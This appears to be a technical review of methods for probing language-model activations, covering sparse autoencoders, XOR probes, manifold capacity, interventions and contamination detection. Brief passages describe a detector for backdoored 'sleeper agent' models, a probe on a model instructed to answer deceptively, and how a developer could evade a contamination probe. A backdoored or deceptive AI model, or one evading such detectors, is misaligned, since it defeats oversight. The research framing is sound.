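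| Each neuron responds to | Neurons | Dimensions spanned by the eight responses | Relative squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature value | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| A combination of two | 12 | 6 | 1.33 |
| A combination of three | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The earlier count for a cube gives 7, 34 and 35 separable balanced dichotomies for these dimensions. The nonlinear mixing that makes more groupings readable therefore also moves the closest responses further apart. Superposition does not have this benefit, because each additional feature adds interference.

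### Does easy separation weaken the linear representation hypothesis?

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Much of the evidence for it is that linear probes can read properties ranging from the sentiment of a text to the state of a game. If probes can also read random groupings, this evidence may be weaker than it seems.

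A probe can succeed with much less structure than the linear representation hypothesis claims. If a network placed the averages of 100 conditions at random points, without organizing them by concept, a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions could still read any property of those conditions. Whether a representation is linear also depends on what one considers the features to be, as Elhage and colleagues note. If every readable grouping counted as a feature, a network with directions for 1,024 nouns would have 2¹⁰²⁴ features, and the hypothesis would rule out almost nothing.

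The hypothesis does rule things out once someone has specified the features, as the case of combined factors shows. A network that stores only tense, language and number, as three directions, cannot have a readable XOR, however wide its layers are, and a probe could refute that claim. Garg and colleagues also list evidence that does not come from probes, in particular experiments that change a model's behavior by moving its activations along a direction. Arbitrary groupings are a weaker explanation for that evidence. Moving an activation by one unit along the label-weighted sum for 1,024 concepts would change the readout of each concept by only about 0.03, half of them upward and half downward, which seems unlikely to have a coherent effect.

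The skeptic is right about probing accuracy when there are few conditions and the probe was trained on all of them. High accuracy is then weak evidence that the property has its own direction, because a probe can also separate scattered points. The objection is much weaker against interventions and against probes that also work on conditions left out of training. The hypothesis may also be true of only some features, since *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than single directions.

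### Telling a feature from an arbitrary union

If a probe direction could be either a feature or a sum over an arbitrary set, finding the network's features without using labels might help determine which it is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find them by learning a dictionary of directions and reconstructing each activation from only a few of them.

The preference for few entries discourages arbitrary unions. Suppose a dictionary replaced one of ten feature directions with the sum of all ten. To reconstruct an activation containing only the replaced feature, the SAE would have to subtract the other nine directions from the sum, using ten entries instead of one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a similar argument about a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own,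 they would also need a word such as "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" allow shorter descriptions.

Peng and colleagues prove this as a theorem. They assume that activations are sparse sums of feature directions, with at most K active at once, and that the inputs include a rich variety of examples of every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer than K entries per input, and any dictionary with fewer entries in total needs at least 2K entries for some input. The theorem does not cover larger dictionaries that also use K entries per input, which could contain all the true features plus some unions or conjunctions of them.

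They tested the theory by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn texts into single vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually 0%. This stability would be surprising if the entries were arbitrary unions. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the entries, because frequent patterns in the text could also make them stable.

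Other results give reasons for caution about SAEs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features, and that a broad feature in a small SAE can split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran experiments in which they knew the true features, and found that the directions in the SAE dictionaries were substantially wrong. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a method that solves for each input's active features separately did not fix this. When given the true dictionary, the same method recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations.

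A low cosine between a probe and every dictionary entry is not proof that the probe reads a union. Garg and colleagues prove that the direction in which a network stores a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that best reads it, because a probe also has to avoid interference from other features. The two directions are guaranteed to be close only if neither vector is much longer than 1.

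Splitting also makes it hard to tell whether a network has a feature for a property such as tense. If an SAE has entries for "walked", "went" and other past-tense forms but none for the past tense, the network may have no past-tense feature, or the SAE may lack it because its dictionary is too small or its sparsity is wrong. Peng and colleagues predict that broad features lost through splitting reappear in even larger SAEs, and they found examples in hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species.

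Testing the probe on verb forms left out of its training gives evidence, without a dictionary, about whether past-tense forms share a component. If the probe's direction is only a sum over the training forms, a new form's direction overlaps with it randomly, and accuracy on new forms should be about 50%. If all past-tense forms share a component, accuracy should be higher. That component might still be something other than tense, such as the ending "-ed", so the left-out forms should include irregular verbs.

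## Dichotomies and manifolds measured in language models

Testing a probe on verb forms left out of its training resembles how neuroscientists measure cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied CCGP to language models and also tried to decode every balanced dichotomy of eight conditions. This comes close to measuring shattering dimensionality (SD), but they do not report the average decoding accuracy over the dichotomies, which would be the SD.

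### A reversal task in text

In each session, a model reads a growing record of trials that use four made-up words, such as "baf". Each line contains one of the words, the correct response (left or right) and a payment of $25 or $5. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct response reverses for all four words without any signal, and later it reverses back. Zeng and Wang call the two sets of rules contexts.

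After a switch, a model that learns each word separately must relearn all four, while a model that infers the context can update all four after one surprising trial. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the next trial with a different word, and classified a session as "inference present" if accuracy on these trials was significantly above 50%. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Only 16.2% of the usable sessions showed inference.

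The eight conditions are the combinations of context, response and payment. For each trial, Zeng and Wang joined the activations from all intermediate layers just before the response into one vector. They then kept enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance. They drew 15 correct trials per condition and trained a linear support vector machine on each of the 35 balanced dichotomies, using five-fold cross-validation.

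They also calculated CCGP and the parallelism score for each dichotomy. The parallelism score uses only the averages of the eight conditions:

1. Pair each of the four conditions on one side with a different condition on the other side.
2. Draw an arrow between the two averages in each pair.
3. Calculate the average cosine between the four arrows.
4. Repeat for all 24 ways of pairing the conditions, and keep the highest result.

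The score is 1 if the arrows are parallel and close to 0 if the conditions lie at random points in a high-dimensional space. Noise within the conditions affects the score only by making the averages less precise, whereas CCGP also falls when the clouds of trials overlap.

The table gives the context results at two points, just before the response and before the model has read the trial's word.

| Context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
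|---|---|---|
| Before the response: decoding accuracy | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| Before the response: CCGP | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Before the response: parallelism score | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| Before the word: decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Before the word: CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| Before the word: parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 |

### How readable the unnamed dichotomies should be

Zeng and Wang name four dichotomies: context, response, payment and a grouping of the words into pairs. They plot the other 31 as unlabeled points and don't state their accuracies, but the task's design shows roughly what accuracies to expect.

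Within each context, every word has its own combination of response and payment, so the eight conditions are also the four words in each of the two contexts. Without noise, a linear decoder would get the following results, depending on what the activations contain:

| Activations contain | Separable balanced dichotomies | Average accuracy over all 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | 1 | 0.63 |
| Word only | 3 | 0.71 |
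| Word and context, added together | 16 | 0.84 |
| A separate direction for each combination | 35 | 1 |

The word is the last thing the model reads before the response, and a decoder can tell any two words apart with about 99% accuracy, even in the lower layers. The 35 dichotomies could therefore average about 0.71 in a model that has no information about the context. Many unnamed dichotomies would be decodable above chance from word differences alone.

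The correct response is a dichotomy that a linear decoder cannot recover from an additive code. It reverses for every word when the context changes, so it is the exclusive-or (XOR) of context and a fixed grouping of the words. A model must combine word and context nonlinearly to produce it. The XOR of context and response is that grouping of the words, so a decoder can recover it as soon as the model has read the word. Whether a dichotomy is simple or complicated for a network therefore depends on the variables the network encodes, which may not be the ones the experimenter used to define the conditions.

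Before the model reads the word, the conditions within a context should be indistinguishable, because they differ only in what comes next. A decoder that classifies context with 92% accuracy should then get about 71% on the 16 dichotomies that divide each context three to one, and 50% on the 18 that divide each context evenly. SD would then be about 0.61.

This also explains why CCGP for context nearly equals ordinary accuracy at this point. Leaving out a condition has the same effect as leaving out random trials, so the high CCGP does not show that the context code generalizes across words.

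### What decoding accuracy can rule out

Zeng and Wang say they included decoding accuracy to rule out the possibility that the abstract structure is "merely an artifact of high-dimensional space". Decoding accuracy cannot do this, because high dimensionality inflates it. If the eight conditions lay at random points in thousands of dimensions, a decoder could read all 35 dichotomies on new trials. Zeng and Wang compared accuracy with accuracy for shuffled trial labels, but that baseline stays near 50% in any number of dimensions.

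Their other two measures suit this purpose better, since randomly placed conditions have a CCGP near chance and a parallelism score near zero. As a baseline for both, Zeng and Wang shuffled the coordinates separately within each condition, which destroys any direction that the conditions share. In sessions with inference, context scored above the 95th percentile of this baseline on both measures.

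CCGP for context was 0.29 in the lower layers of the base models, far below chance, probably because the decoder relied on the words. Each test leaves out one condition from each context, and in 12 of the 16 possible choices the two conditions involve different words. If a test leaves out "baf" in the first context and "teq" in the second, the decoder is trained on "baf" only in the second context and "teq" only in the first, so it gets both wrong if it relies on the words.

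Zeng and Wang avoided the problem in a second analysis by training the decoder on two words and testing it on the other two. CCGP for context was then 0.754 without inference and 0.850 with it, compared with 0.576 and 0.666 in the table. This analysis is better evidence that the models have a context code that works for different words.

Ordinary decoding accuracy for context was also below chance in the lower layers, at 0.346 without inference and 0.449 with it. A likely cause is the equal number of trials per condition. If the test fold happens to contain many trials of "baf" in the first context, most of the "baf" trials left for training come from the second. A decoder that can identify the word but not the context will then predict the wrong context.

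None of these analyses tests whether a decoder can memorize individual blocks, the runs of 15 to 32 trials within one context. A session has only 10 to 16 blocks, and trials from the same block can appear in both the training and test data. If the activations encode position in the text, a decoder could use it to learn each block's context. CCGP would not detect this, because the held-out conditions come from the same blocks as the training conditions. A control task with one random label per block would measure the effect, and testing on blocks held out of training would remove it.

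### Does the geometry help the models infer the context?

Sessions with inference had higher scores for context on all three measures, but the comparison mixes models of different sizes. Larger models showed inference more often (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.83), and context was also easier to decode from them. Zeng and Wang's significance test shuffles the two types of session across all models, so it cannot separate the effect of inference from that of size. Within the sessions that showed inference, the context code was weaker on error trials, especially by the parallelism score, and model size is less likely to explain this difference.

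The researchers also fine-tuned the models on records of the task, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. The parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666, although the training did not reward either directly. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to make the arrows for context, response and payment more parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first inference trial from 45% to 63%.

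The second intervention is good evidence that changing the activations can change the behavior, but weaker evidence that parallelism was responsible. The training calculated the arrows from the true context, response and payment of every trial, so the models may have benefited from being shown which trials belonged together. Training with equally informative labels but a different geometric target would help distinguish these explanations.

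### Reading the exclusive-or of unrelated features

The response in the reversal task is an XOR that a model needs. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found that a linear probe can sometimes also read XORs that seem useless to the model, although Marks was trying to show the opposite.

Marks used 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing the word "not". Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", chosen independently of the rest of the statement. Marks recorded the 5,120-dimensional activation at the final period from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. Marks then trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%.

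The probes detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. They also succeeded on XORs involving the truth of the statement, and on texts with unrelated endings such as "true banana" or "false shed". Their success on held-out statements shows that the network had not simply added one vector for "Alice" and another for "not".

Marks shuffled the weights within each of the network's parameters to test whether the XOR was readable just because features had passed through many nonlinear layers. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but they did no better than 75% on the XOR. A hyperplane can always reach 75% by cutting off one of the four combinations, so that score is not evidence of an XOR direction. The readable XOR in the original network seems to depend on something the network learned in training.

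The result raised a problem for probes in general, because a truth probe trained only on statements that begin with "Alice:" would give some weight to the XOR of truth and "Alice", whose relation to truth reverses in statements that begin with "Bob:". If the truth and XOR directions were equally strong, accuracy on "Bob:" statements would fall to 50%, as CCGP for color falls to chance when the four colored shapes form a regular tetrahedron.

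In practice, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on statements with it. The successful transfer may be partly because XOR directions are weaker than those of the original features. The word "not" aligned with the first principal component and "Alice" with the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward. A probe trained on all four combinations can still read the XOR from a weak direction if there is little noise along it, but that direction does little harm to a probe for one of the original features.

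Marks and other LessWrong users proposed several explanations:

- **Interference between computations.** A network may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads. A consistent difference, however small, can make the XOR readable.
- **Redundancy.** One commenter passed artificial features through random layers with ReLU functions, and found that XOR became readable if the input contained many copies of each feature. This makes accidental XORs more plausible, although the shuffled LLaMA network did not have them.
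- **Correlated features.** A model may compute many useful features that are each slightly related to the conjunction of the two original ones. A probe could combine them into an XOR. Marks gave this explanation the most weight, but found it surprising that such a mixture would support nearly perfect accuracy.
- **Usefulness.** A model may compute many combinations early because it does not yet know which ones later layers will need. An XOR with "not" could also be directly useful for working out what a sentence means.

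Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied a small network that had to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs with a limited number of neurons. In an earlier LessWrong post on the same problem, *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, Newgas reported that the network learned a dense solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output. In a comment on Marks's post, Newgas argues that such a circuit makes every logical combination of two inputs linearly readable, including XOR, even if training rewarded only a different combination. This mechanism could make XOR readable by accident, but a toy network cannot show that LLaMA uses it.

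Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. One commenter tested another model on product reviews preceded by "Alice" or "Bob". Probes classified the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR of the two. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Both reports were informal, and the first commenter called the result low-confidence.

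Even in LLaMA, the principle cannot extend to every combination of many features. A commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that making the XOR of every subset of n features linearly readable takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions. In 5,120 dimensions, this is impossible for more than 24 features. A model could still make all 276 pairwise XORs of 24 features readable, which would be enough to mislead someone who assumed that every readable grouping was a feature.

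### Manifold capacity

SD and XOR probes ask which groupings of a fixed set of conditions a hyperplane can separate. Manifold capacity instead measures how many conditions a space can hold before random groupings stop being separable. Each condition is a cloud of points, and every point in a cloud gets the same label:

1. Take P clouds and give each one a random label.
2. Project the activations onto a random subspace of N dimensions.
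3. Check whether a hyperplane in the subspace separates the two labels completely.
4. Repeat with many labels and subspaces, and find the N at which half of the attempts succeed.

The capacity is P/N for that N. It is 2 when each cloud is a single point, as in Cover's theorem, and lower for larger clouds. If each cloud extends without limit in D directions, the capacity is 2/(1 + 2D), or about 0.1 for ten directions. Capacity therefore accounts for the noise that makes an SD score computed only from averages uninformative in a wide network.

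Mamou, Le and colleagues introduced the measure to language models in 2020, in *Emergence of separable manifolds in deep language representations*. They found that in BERT and related models, clouds of words with the same part of speech became easier to separate from one another in deeper layers, especially when the words were ambiguous.

### Separability while a model reasons

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked capacity as models wrote out their reasoning. In the main task, models evaluated a nested logical expression with 31 operations, each a node in a tree. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solved 99.2% of 256 such expressions when it worked through the nodes in order, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

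The prompt made the model use the same headings for every node, so the researchers could compare activations from equivalent points in different solutions. For each node, they sorted the 256 activations into two clouds according to whether the node's correct value was true or false. They then calculated N*, the average number of random dimensions needed to separate the two clouds, and defined capacity as 2/N*. Because they used two clouds with their real labels instead of many clouds with random labels, this capacity measures how well one particular grouping stands out, not how many groupings are separable.

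At layer 20, the capacity for a node's value rose sharply just before the model wrote the value, then fell. It rose again, less strongly, when the model needed the value to evaluate the parent node. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, and in a second task, deciding whether a person described in a paragraph met a set of criteria.

Chun and colleagues tested whether the second rise occurs simply because the model is about to write the earlier value again. They told the model to replace the logical expression in each step with asterisks, and capacity for the earlier values still rose. This suggests that the rise comes from computing the parent's value.

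Linear probes and capacity both showed a value as most readable at the same point. While the model worked on the next two nodes, probe accuracy stayed above 90%, but capacity fell almost to its random baseline. Chun and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy shows that a model has retained information, while high capacity shows that the information is ready for computation.

The difference between the measures does not require such an interpretation. A probe is trained to find the best direction, while capacity depends on how prominent the grouping is in random subspaces. If 256 activations pointed in unrelated directions, N* would be about 128 by Cover's theorem, and capacity would be about 0.016. In the earlier simplified example, where tense accounted for 0.25% of an activation's squared length, capacity for 256 sentences would be only slightly higher, at about 0.019, even though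 a probe trained on 200 sentences would classify new ones with about 97% accuracy.

Capacity may therefore fall because the model adds information about the next node, which makes the old value a smaller part of the activation. Later layers may still be able to use the value, since their weights are also trained and can read a particular direction much as a probe does. One could test whether the value is still available by removing the probe's direction after capacity has fallen and checking whether the model's next steps change.

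Chun and colleagues have some further evidence that the representation changes in kind. The hyperplane that best separated a node's values while the model was solving that node was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated them when the model recalled the value. Recall directions were similar across nodes in the same position below their parent, as if the model used one direction for the left input and another for the right. A probe trained at one of these moments might therefore fail at the other, even if a new probe could read the value at both.

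### Intrinsic dimension across layers

Researchers can also measure the dimensionality of activations without sorting them into conditions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng et al., 2025) estimated intrinsic dimension layer by layer in five language models. It found a phase of high intrinsic dimension partway through each network, and associated it with the first layers whose activations transfer well to other language tasks. Models that entered this phase earlier tended to be better at predicting text.

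Intrinsic dimension describes the surface formed by all the activations together, whereas SD depends on where particular conditions lie relative to one another and to the noise. This peak in intrinsic dimension therefore does not imply a peak in SD.

Chun and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension and participation ratio both stayed at around 10 throughout the reasoning, while the capacity for individual values rose and fell. An overall estimate of dimensionality cannot show which values are separable at a given moment.

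Intrinsic dimension and SD can move in opposite directions. Adding sentences on more topics to each of eight conditions makes the activations vary in more ways, which tends to raise their intrinsic dimension. The same variation makes the conditions overlap more and lowers SD. If all sentences within each condition had the same activation, the data would be eight isolated points, with an intrinsic dimension of zero and an SD that could be as high as 1.

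## What a probing result can and cannot support

Probing accuracy, shattering dimensionality, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension all describe how a network's activations are arranged. None of them alone can show that the network represents or uses a property such as tense.

High accuracy on new sentences is nearly enough to support the claim that tense is decodable. The experimenter also has to compare that accuracy with the score for always guessing the most common label, keep near-copies of test sentences out of the training set, and say which dataset and type of probe the result applies to.

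To claim that the network represents tense itself, the experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations. A control task tests whether the probe has memorized verb forms, and a classifier given only the text tests whether superficial differences between the sentences are enough to predict tense. The probe should also work on verbs left out of its training data.

To claim that the network uses tense, the experimenter has to change the activations and show that the output changes as the claim predicts.

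### Properties a network did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes find only what a network's training task requires. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help an encoder choose the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

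They then trained small perceptrons to predict the tense of new sentences. With an encoder that averaged the states of a recurrent network, the probes reached 82.8% accuracy when the encoder had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on ordinary pairs. Results were similar for subject number and object number. The words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test data, so the probes could not have succeeded by memorizing those words.

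Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, accuracy for tense in this type of encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance (50%). In artificial tasks, the networks even encoded properties that were pure noise with respect to the training task.

The automatic rule for identifying tense agreed with the established labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. But a few such sentences are unlikely to explain why accuracy hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence that a property can be decodable without having been useful for the task, although it doesn't show that the trained encoder ignored tense.

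### Removing, swapping and steering

Testing for use requires an intervention. Suppose ŵ is the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The experimenter can change an activation h in three ways while the model is running:

- **Removal** deletes the component along the probe's direction: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ. If the model needs what lies along ŵ, its performance should fall.
- **Swapping** replaces that component with the one from another input g: h′ = h + ((g − h)·ŵ)ŵ. If g is in the past tense and h in the present, the model should continue as if the sentence were in the past tense.
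- **Steering** adds a chosen amount of the direction: h′ = h + aŵ. The output should shift further as a increases, at least until the activation becomes so unusual that the model breaks down.

Swapping keeps the component within its naturally occurring range, while steering may push it outside. Both test whether changing the component is sufficient to change the output. Removal is meant to test whether the component is necessary.

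Experiments that intervene on a direction in a model's activations need a comparison with other directions, because any large enough change can disrupt the model. The effect should also be specific to the property being tested. If removing a tense direction makes the model write ungrammatical text of every kind, the experimenter has learned little about tense.

### When a new probe recovers the property

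Removing one direction often leaves the property readable. Jiang showed this in small models trained on the odd-or-even, bracket and rearrangement tasks. The models had four layers and 128 dimensions, and were of five types: a transformer, the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2, and the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU. Jiang removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 1.

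Suppose a network stores two copies of the same label y, so that its activation is (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Removing what the probe reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model also fails if its later layers read the first coordinate, but its output doesn't change if they read the second. In both cases y is still in the activation, so the experiment hasn't tested whether the model could do without it.

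Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in performance nor a small one shows whether the model needed the property. But if removing the probe's direction causes a large drop and removing other directions with the same variance does no damage, later layers must depend on something along the probe's direction, even if another copy of the information exists. A drop near zero is much weaker evidence about use, because the model may be reading the other copy. Barez and colleagues also warn that unchanged performance doesn't show whether the model needed the property, but they treat substantial damage from removing a single direction as evidence that the information contributes to the behavior.

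A better test of necessity is iterative nullspace projection, which removes a probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang removed all the directions found this way and compared the damage with the damage from removing an equal number of random directions. The table shows what share of its advantage over chance the model lost.

| Models and task | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
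|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, odd or even and rearrangements (nine of ten combinations) | 66–100 | 78–98% | 0–4% |
| Small Mamba, odd or even | 72 on average | 46% | 0% |
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Small Mamba and Mamba-2, brackets | 32 | 56% and 67% | 3% and 1% |
| Pythia-160M, odd or even | up to 256 | 71% | 2% |
| Mamba-130M, odd or even | up to 256 | 89% | 1% |

The large losses in the first row are not very surprising. Most of these tests erased information from the last of four layers, after which apparently only a normalization step and the output layer remain. The output layer is itself a linear classifier, so it can hardly decode the answer once no linear probe can. The bracket results are stronger evidence because those tests erased information from earlier layers, and the remaining layers could have recovered the count nonlinearly.

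In the two pretrained models, which Jiang had fine-tuned on the task, the erasure was incomplete. Across both models and two tasks, only four of 16 runs reduced new probes to chance accuracy before reaching the limit of 256 directions, a third of the layer's dimensions. The measured losses therefore probably underestimate the loss from a complete erasure. They also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for Pythia.

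Even complete linear erasure can leave information in a nonlinear form. In one run of the small Mamba, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy at distinguishing odd from even to 51.4%, but the model's performance did not drop.

The layer where a probe reads a property most accurately may be the wrong one to intervene on. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy on the bracket task peaked in the last of 12 layers, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

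### Directions that read well but steer badly

A probe can predict a property accurately along a direction that has almost no effect on the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least-squares probes, which have no weight penalty, with ridge probes, which penalize the squared length of the weights. On Llama-2-7B, the unpenalized probe had a loss of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on held-out data, while the ridge probe had losses of 0.27 and 0.28. Steering with the unpenalized probe gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Steering with the ridge probe reduced it to 7.1.

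In this case, the held-out test was enough to show that the unpenalized probe was worse. In a second experiment, based on a hidden Markov model, the unpenalized probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's held-out loss, yet steering with it still had virtually no effect.

The activations varied very little along the unpenalized probe's direction, and the model may hardly respond to such directions. The ridge probe had an advantage in this comparison because the study chose its penalty to minimize the intervention loss. Experimenters usually choose the penalty by held-out accuracy, which may give less faithful steering.

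The difference between reading information from activations and steering a model with it also varies between models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes for two models that process both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points on spatial reasoning. In BAGEL's image-understanding pathway, the single-direction effect was not significant, and removing 16 directions did not have a selective effect. The paper suggests that the spatial information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities.

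Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe direction that did affect behavior. They used a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

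Removing features that ranked near the top both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The first group had an advantage by design, since the researchers had chosen it partly for its influence on the answer. The contrast was also smaller, 12.2% compared with 8.5%, when they ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other. The result therefore supports the modest conclusion that an experimenter cannot tell from the probe's weights alone which features matter most to the model.

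In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true, so the flips did not make the model more honest. An intervention can therefore control an answer without controlling the property the probe is named after.

### Surface differences that random labels miss

Interventions test how an activation affects later computation. A separate problem arises if the labels coincide with a superficial feature of the input. Random labels cannot reveal this problem, because assigning labels at random also breaks their link to the superficial feature.

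A model's score on a benchmark may be too high because the questions were in its training data. Researchers have tried to detect this contamination by training a probe to distinguish questions the model has seen from ones it hasn't. In WikiMIA, a dataset for this purpose, the seen texts are older Wikipedia passages and the unseen ones describe later events. Braun found that a classifier with no access to the model under test could tell them apart with about 86% accuracy. A control probe trained on random labels would have scored at chance on held-out texts, and the experimenter might have concluded from this that the original probe detected memorization.

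Braun therefore requires a random-label task and the strongest classifier one can build from surface features as controls. The surface features include word embeddings without context, short character sequences, length, punctuation, and the text's probability under an independent language model. On two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus with a separate held-out portion, this classifier scored 49–52%, so a successful probe there would have been much more convincing.

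Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's is an unreliable correction. In Braun's simulations without contamination, surface accuracy fell from 65% to 57% as the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200, because a classifier with more features needs more data to find the useful ones. This weaker baseline alone made the probe appear to have an advantage. A test of the largest such advantage across layers falsely detected contamination in 3% of simulations with 96 features and 99% with 1,200.

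A better solution is to design the data so that surface features cannot help. Braun used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had put a random subset of a benchmark's questions into its training data, either 7 or 50 times each. The surface classifier scored 51–52%, as expected from a random split. Braun found no reliable evidence of memorization at either repetition count. One of four comparisons initially had a p-value of 0.0075, but it rose to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for uncertainty in the baseline.

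The position of the activation also matters. A probe that reads the activation after the correct answer has appeared in the text may detect whether the model assigns that answer a high probability. It could then separate the two sets because the model does better on one of them, which is the difference contamination was supposed to explain. Braun recommends reading the activation before the answer.

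### Detectors and explanations

How much these problems matter depends on what the probe is for. Someone who wants to flag false statements needs a detector that is accurate on the statements it will be used on. The detector can rely on a superficial cue as long as the cue stays reliable, and it does not need to show how the model works.

Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The detector's direction was the difference between average activations for contrasting texts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector's training data included neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, but its AUROC for detecting triggered behavior was over 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that activations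 for normal and triggered behavior were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, we can learn little about the mechanism from this result, though the detector still works. It may work less well on harmful behavior that nobody deliberately trained into the model, since the activations may then be closer together.

A detector's test data should resemble its future inputs in topic, style and how often the target appears. If a detector classifies 94% of true statements and 94% of false ones correctly, but only 1% of its inputs are false, about 86% of the statements it flags as false will be true. A detector also has to withstand attempts to evade it. Braun warns that a developer could remove the linear trace of contamination and keep most of the benefit of contamination, so such a probe is unsuitable for auditing an uncooperative developer.

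Accuracy is not enough to judge whether a probe explains how the model works. A probe can be accurate for a superficial reason and be useless as an explanation. The model may also use a direction that predicts the label with only mediocre accuracy.

Probing can also be useful without interventions. Each module of a transformer normalizes the residual stream and then applies linear maps to it. If a linear probe can decode a property there, a single neuron in the next multilayer perceptron can in principle do so with the same weights. Linear decodability therefore shows what later layers can access with little computation, even if they don't currently do so. This helps when comparing layers or deciding where to run more demanding interventions. For sensitive information such as a person's gender, decodability may be the whole concern, because anyone with the activations could extract it.

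A successful linear probe can support the claim that a property is available to later layers. It cannot show that the property is special, since those layers could access thousands of arbitrary groupings of the inputs just as easily. A failed linear probe also does not show that the next layer lacks access to the property, because several neurons together can compute an exclusive-or that no single neuron could.

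### Auditing a probe for false statements

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model represents that statements such as "Paris is in Japan" are false. The auditor has 2,000 statements on five topics, half of them false, and records an activation of 4,096 numbers at the end of each statement. A linear probe trained on 1,600 of the statements classifies 94% of the other 400 correctly. These results and those that follow are invented.

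The probe's perfect training accuracy is uninformative because there are fewer training statements than dimensions. The held-out accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The auditor can claim that the activations contain something that distinguishes the false statements from the true ones in this dataset.

For a control task, the auditor assigns each final word, such as "Japan", one fixed random label. A new probe predicts these labels with 97% accuracy, compared with the original probe's 94% on the real labels, so selectivity is −3 points. Memorizing final words seems easy, but it would help with the real labels only if some words occurred mostly in false statements. A lookup table of each word's most frequent real label is only 56% accurate, so memorized final words can explain little of the original probe's accuracy. The result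 still supports the claim that the real labels can be decoded from the activations.

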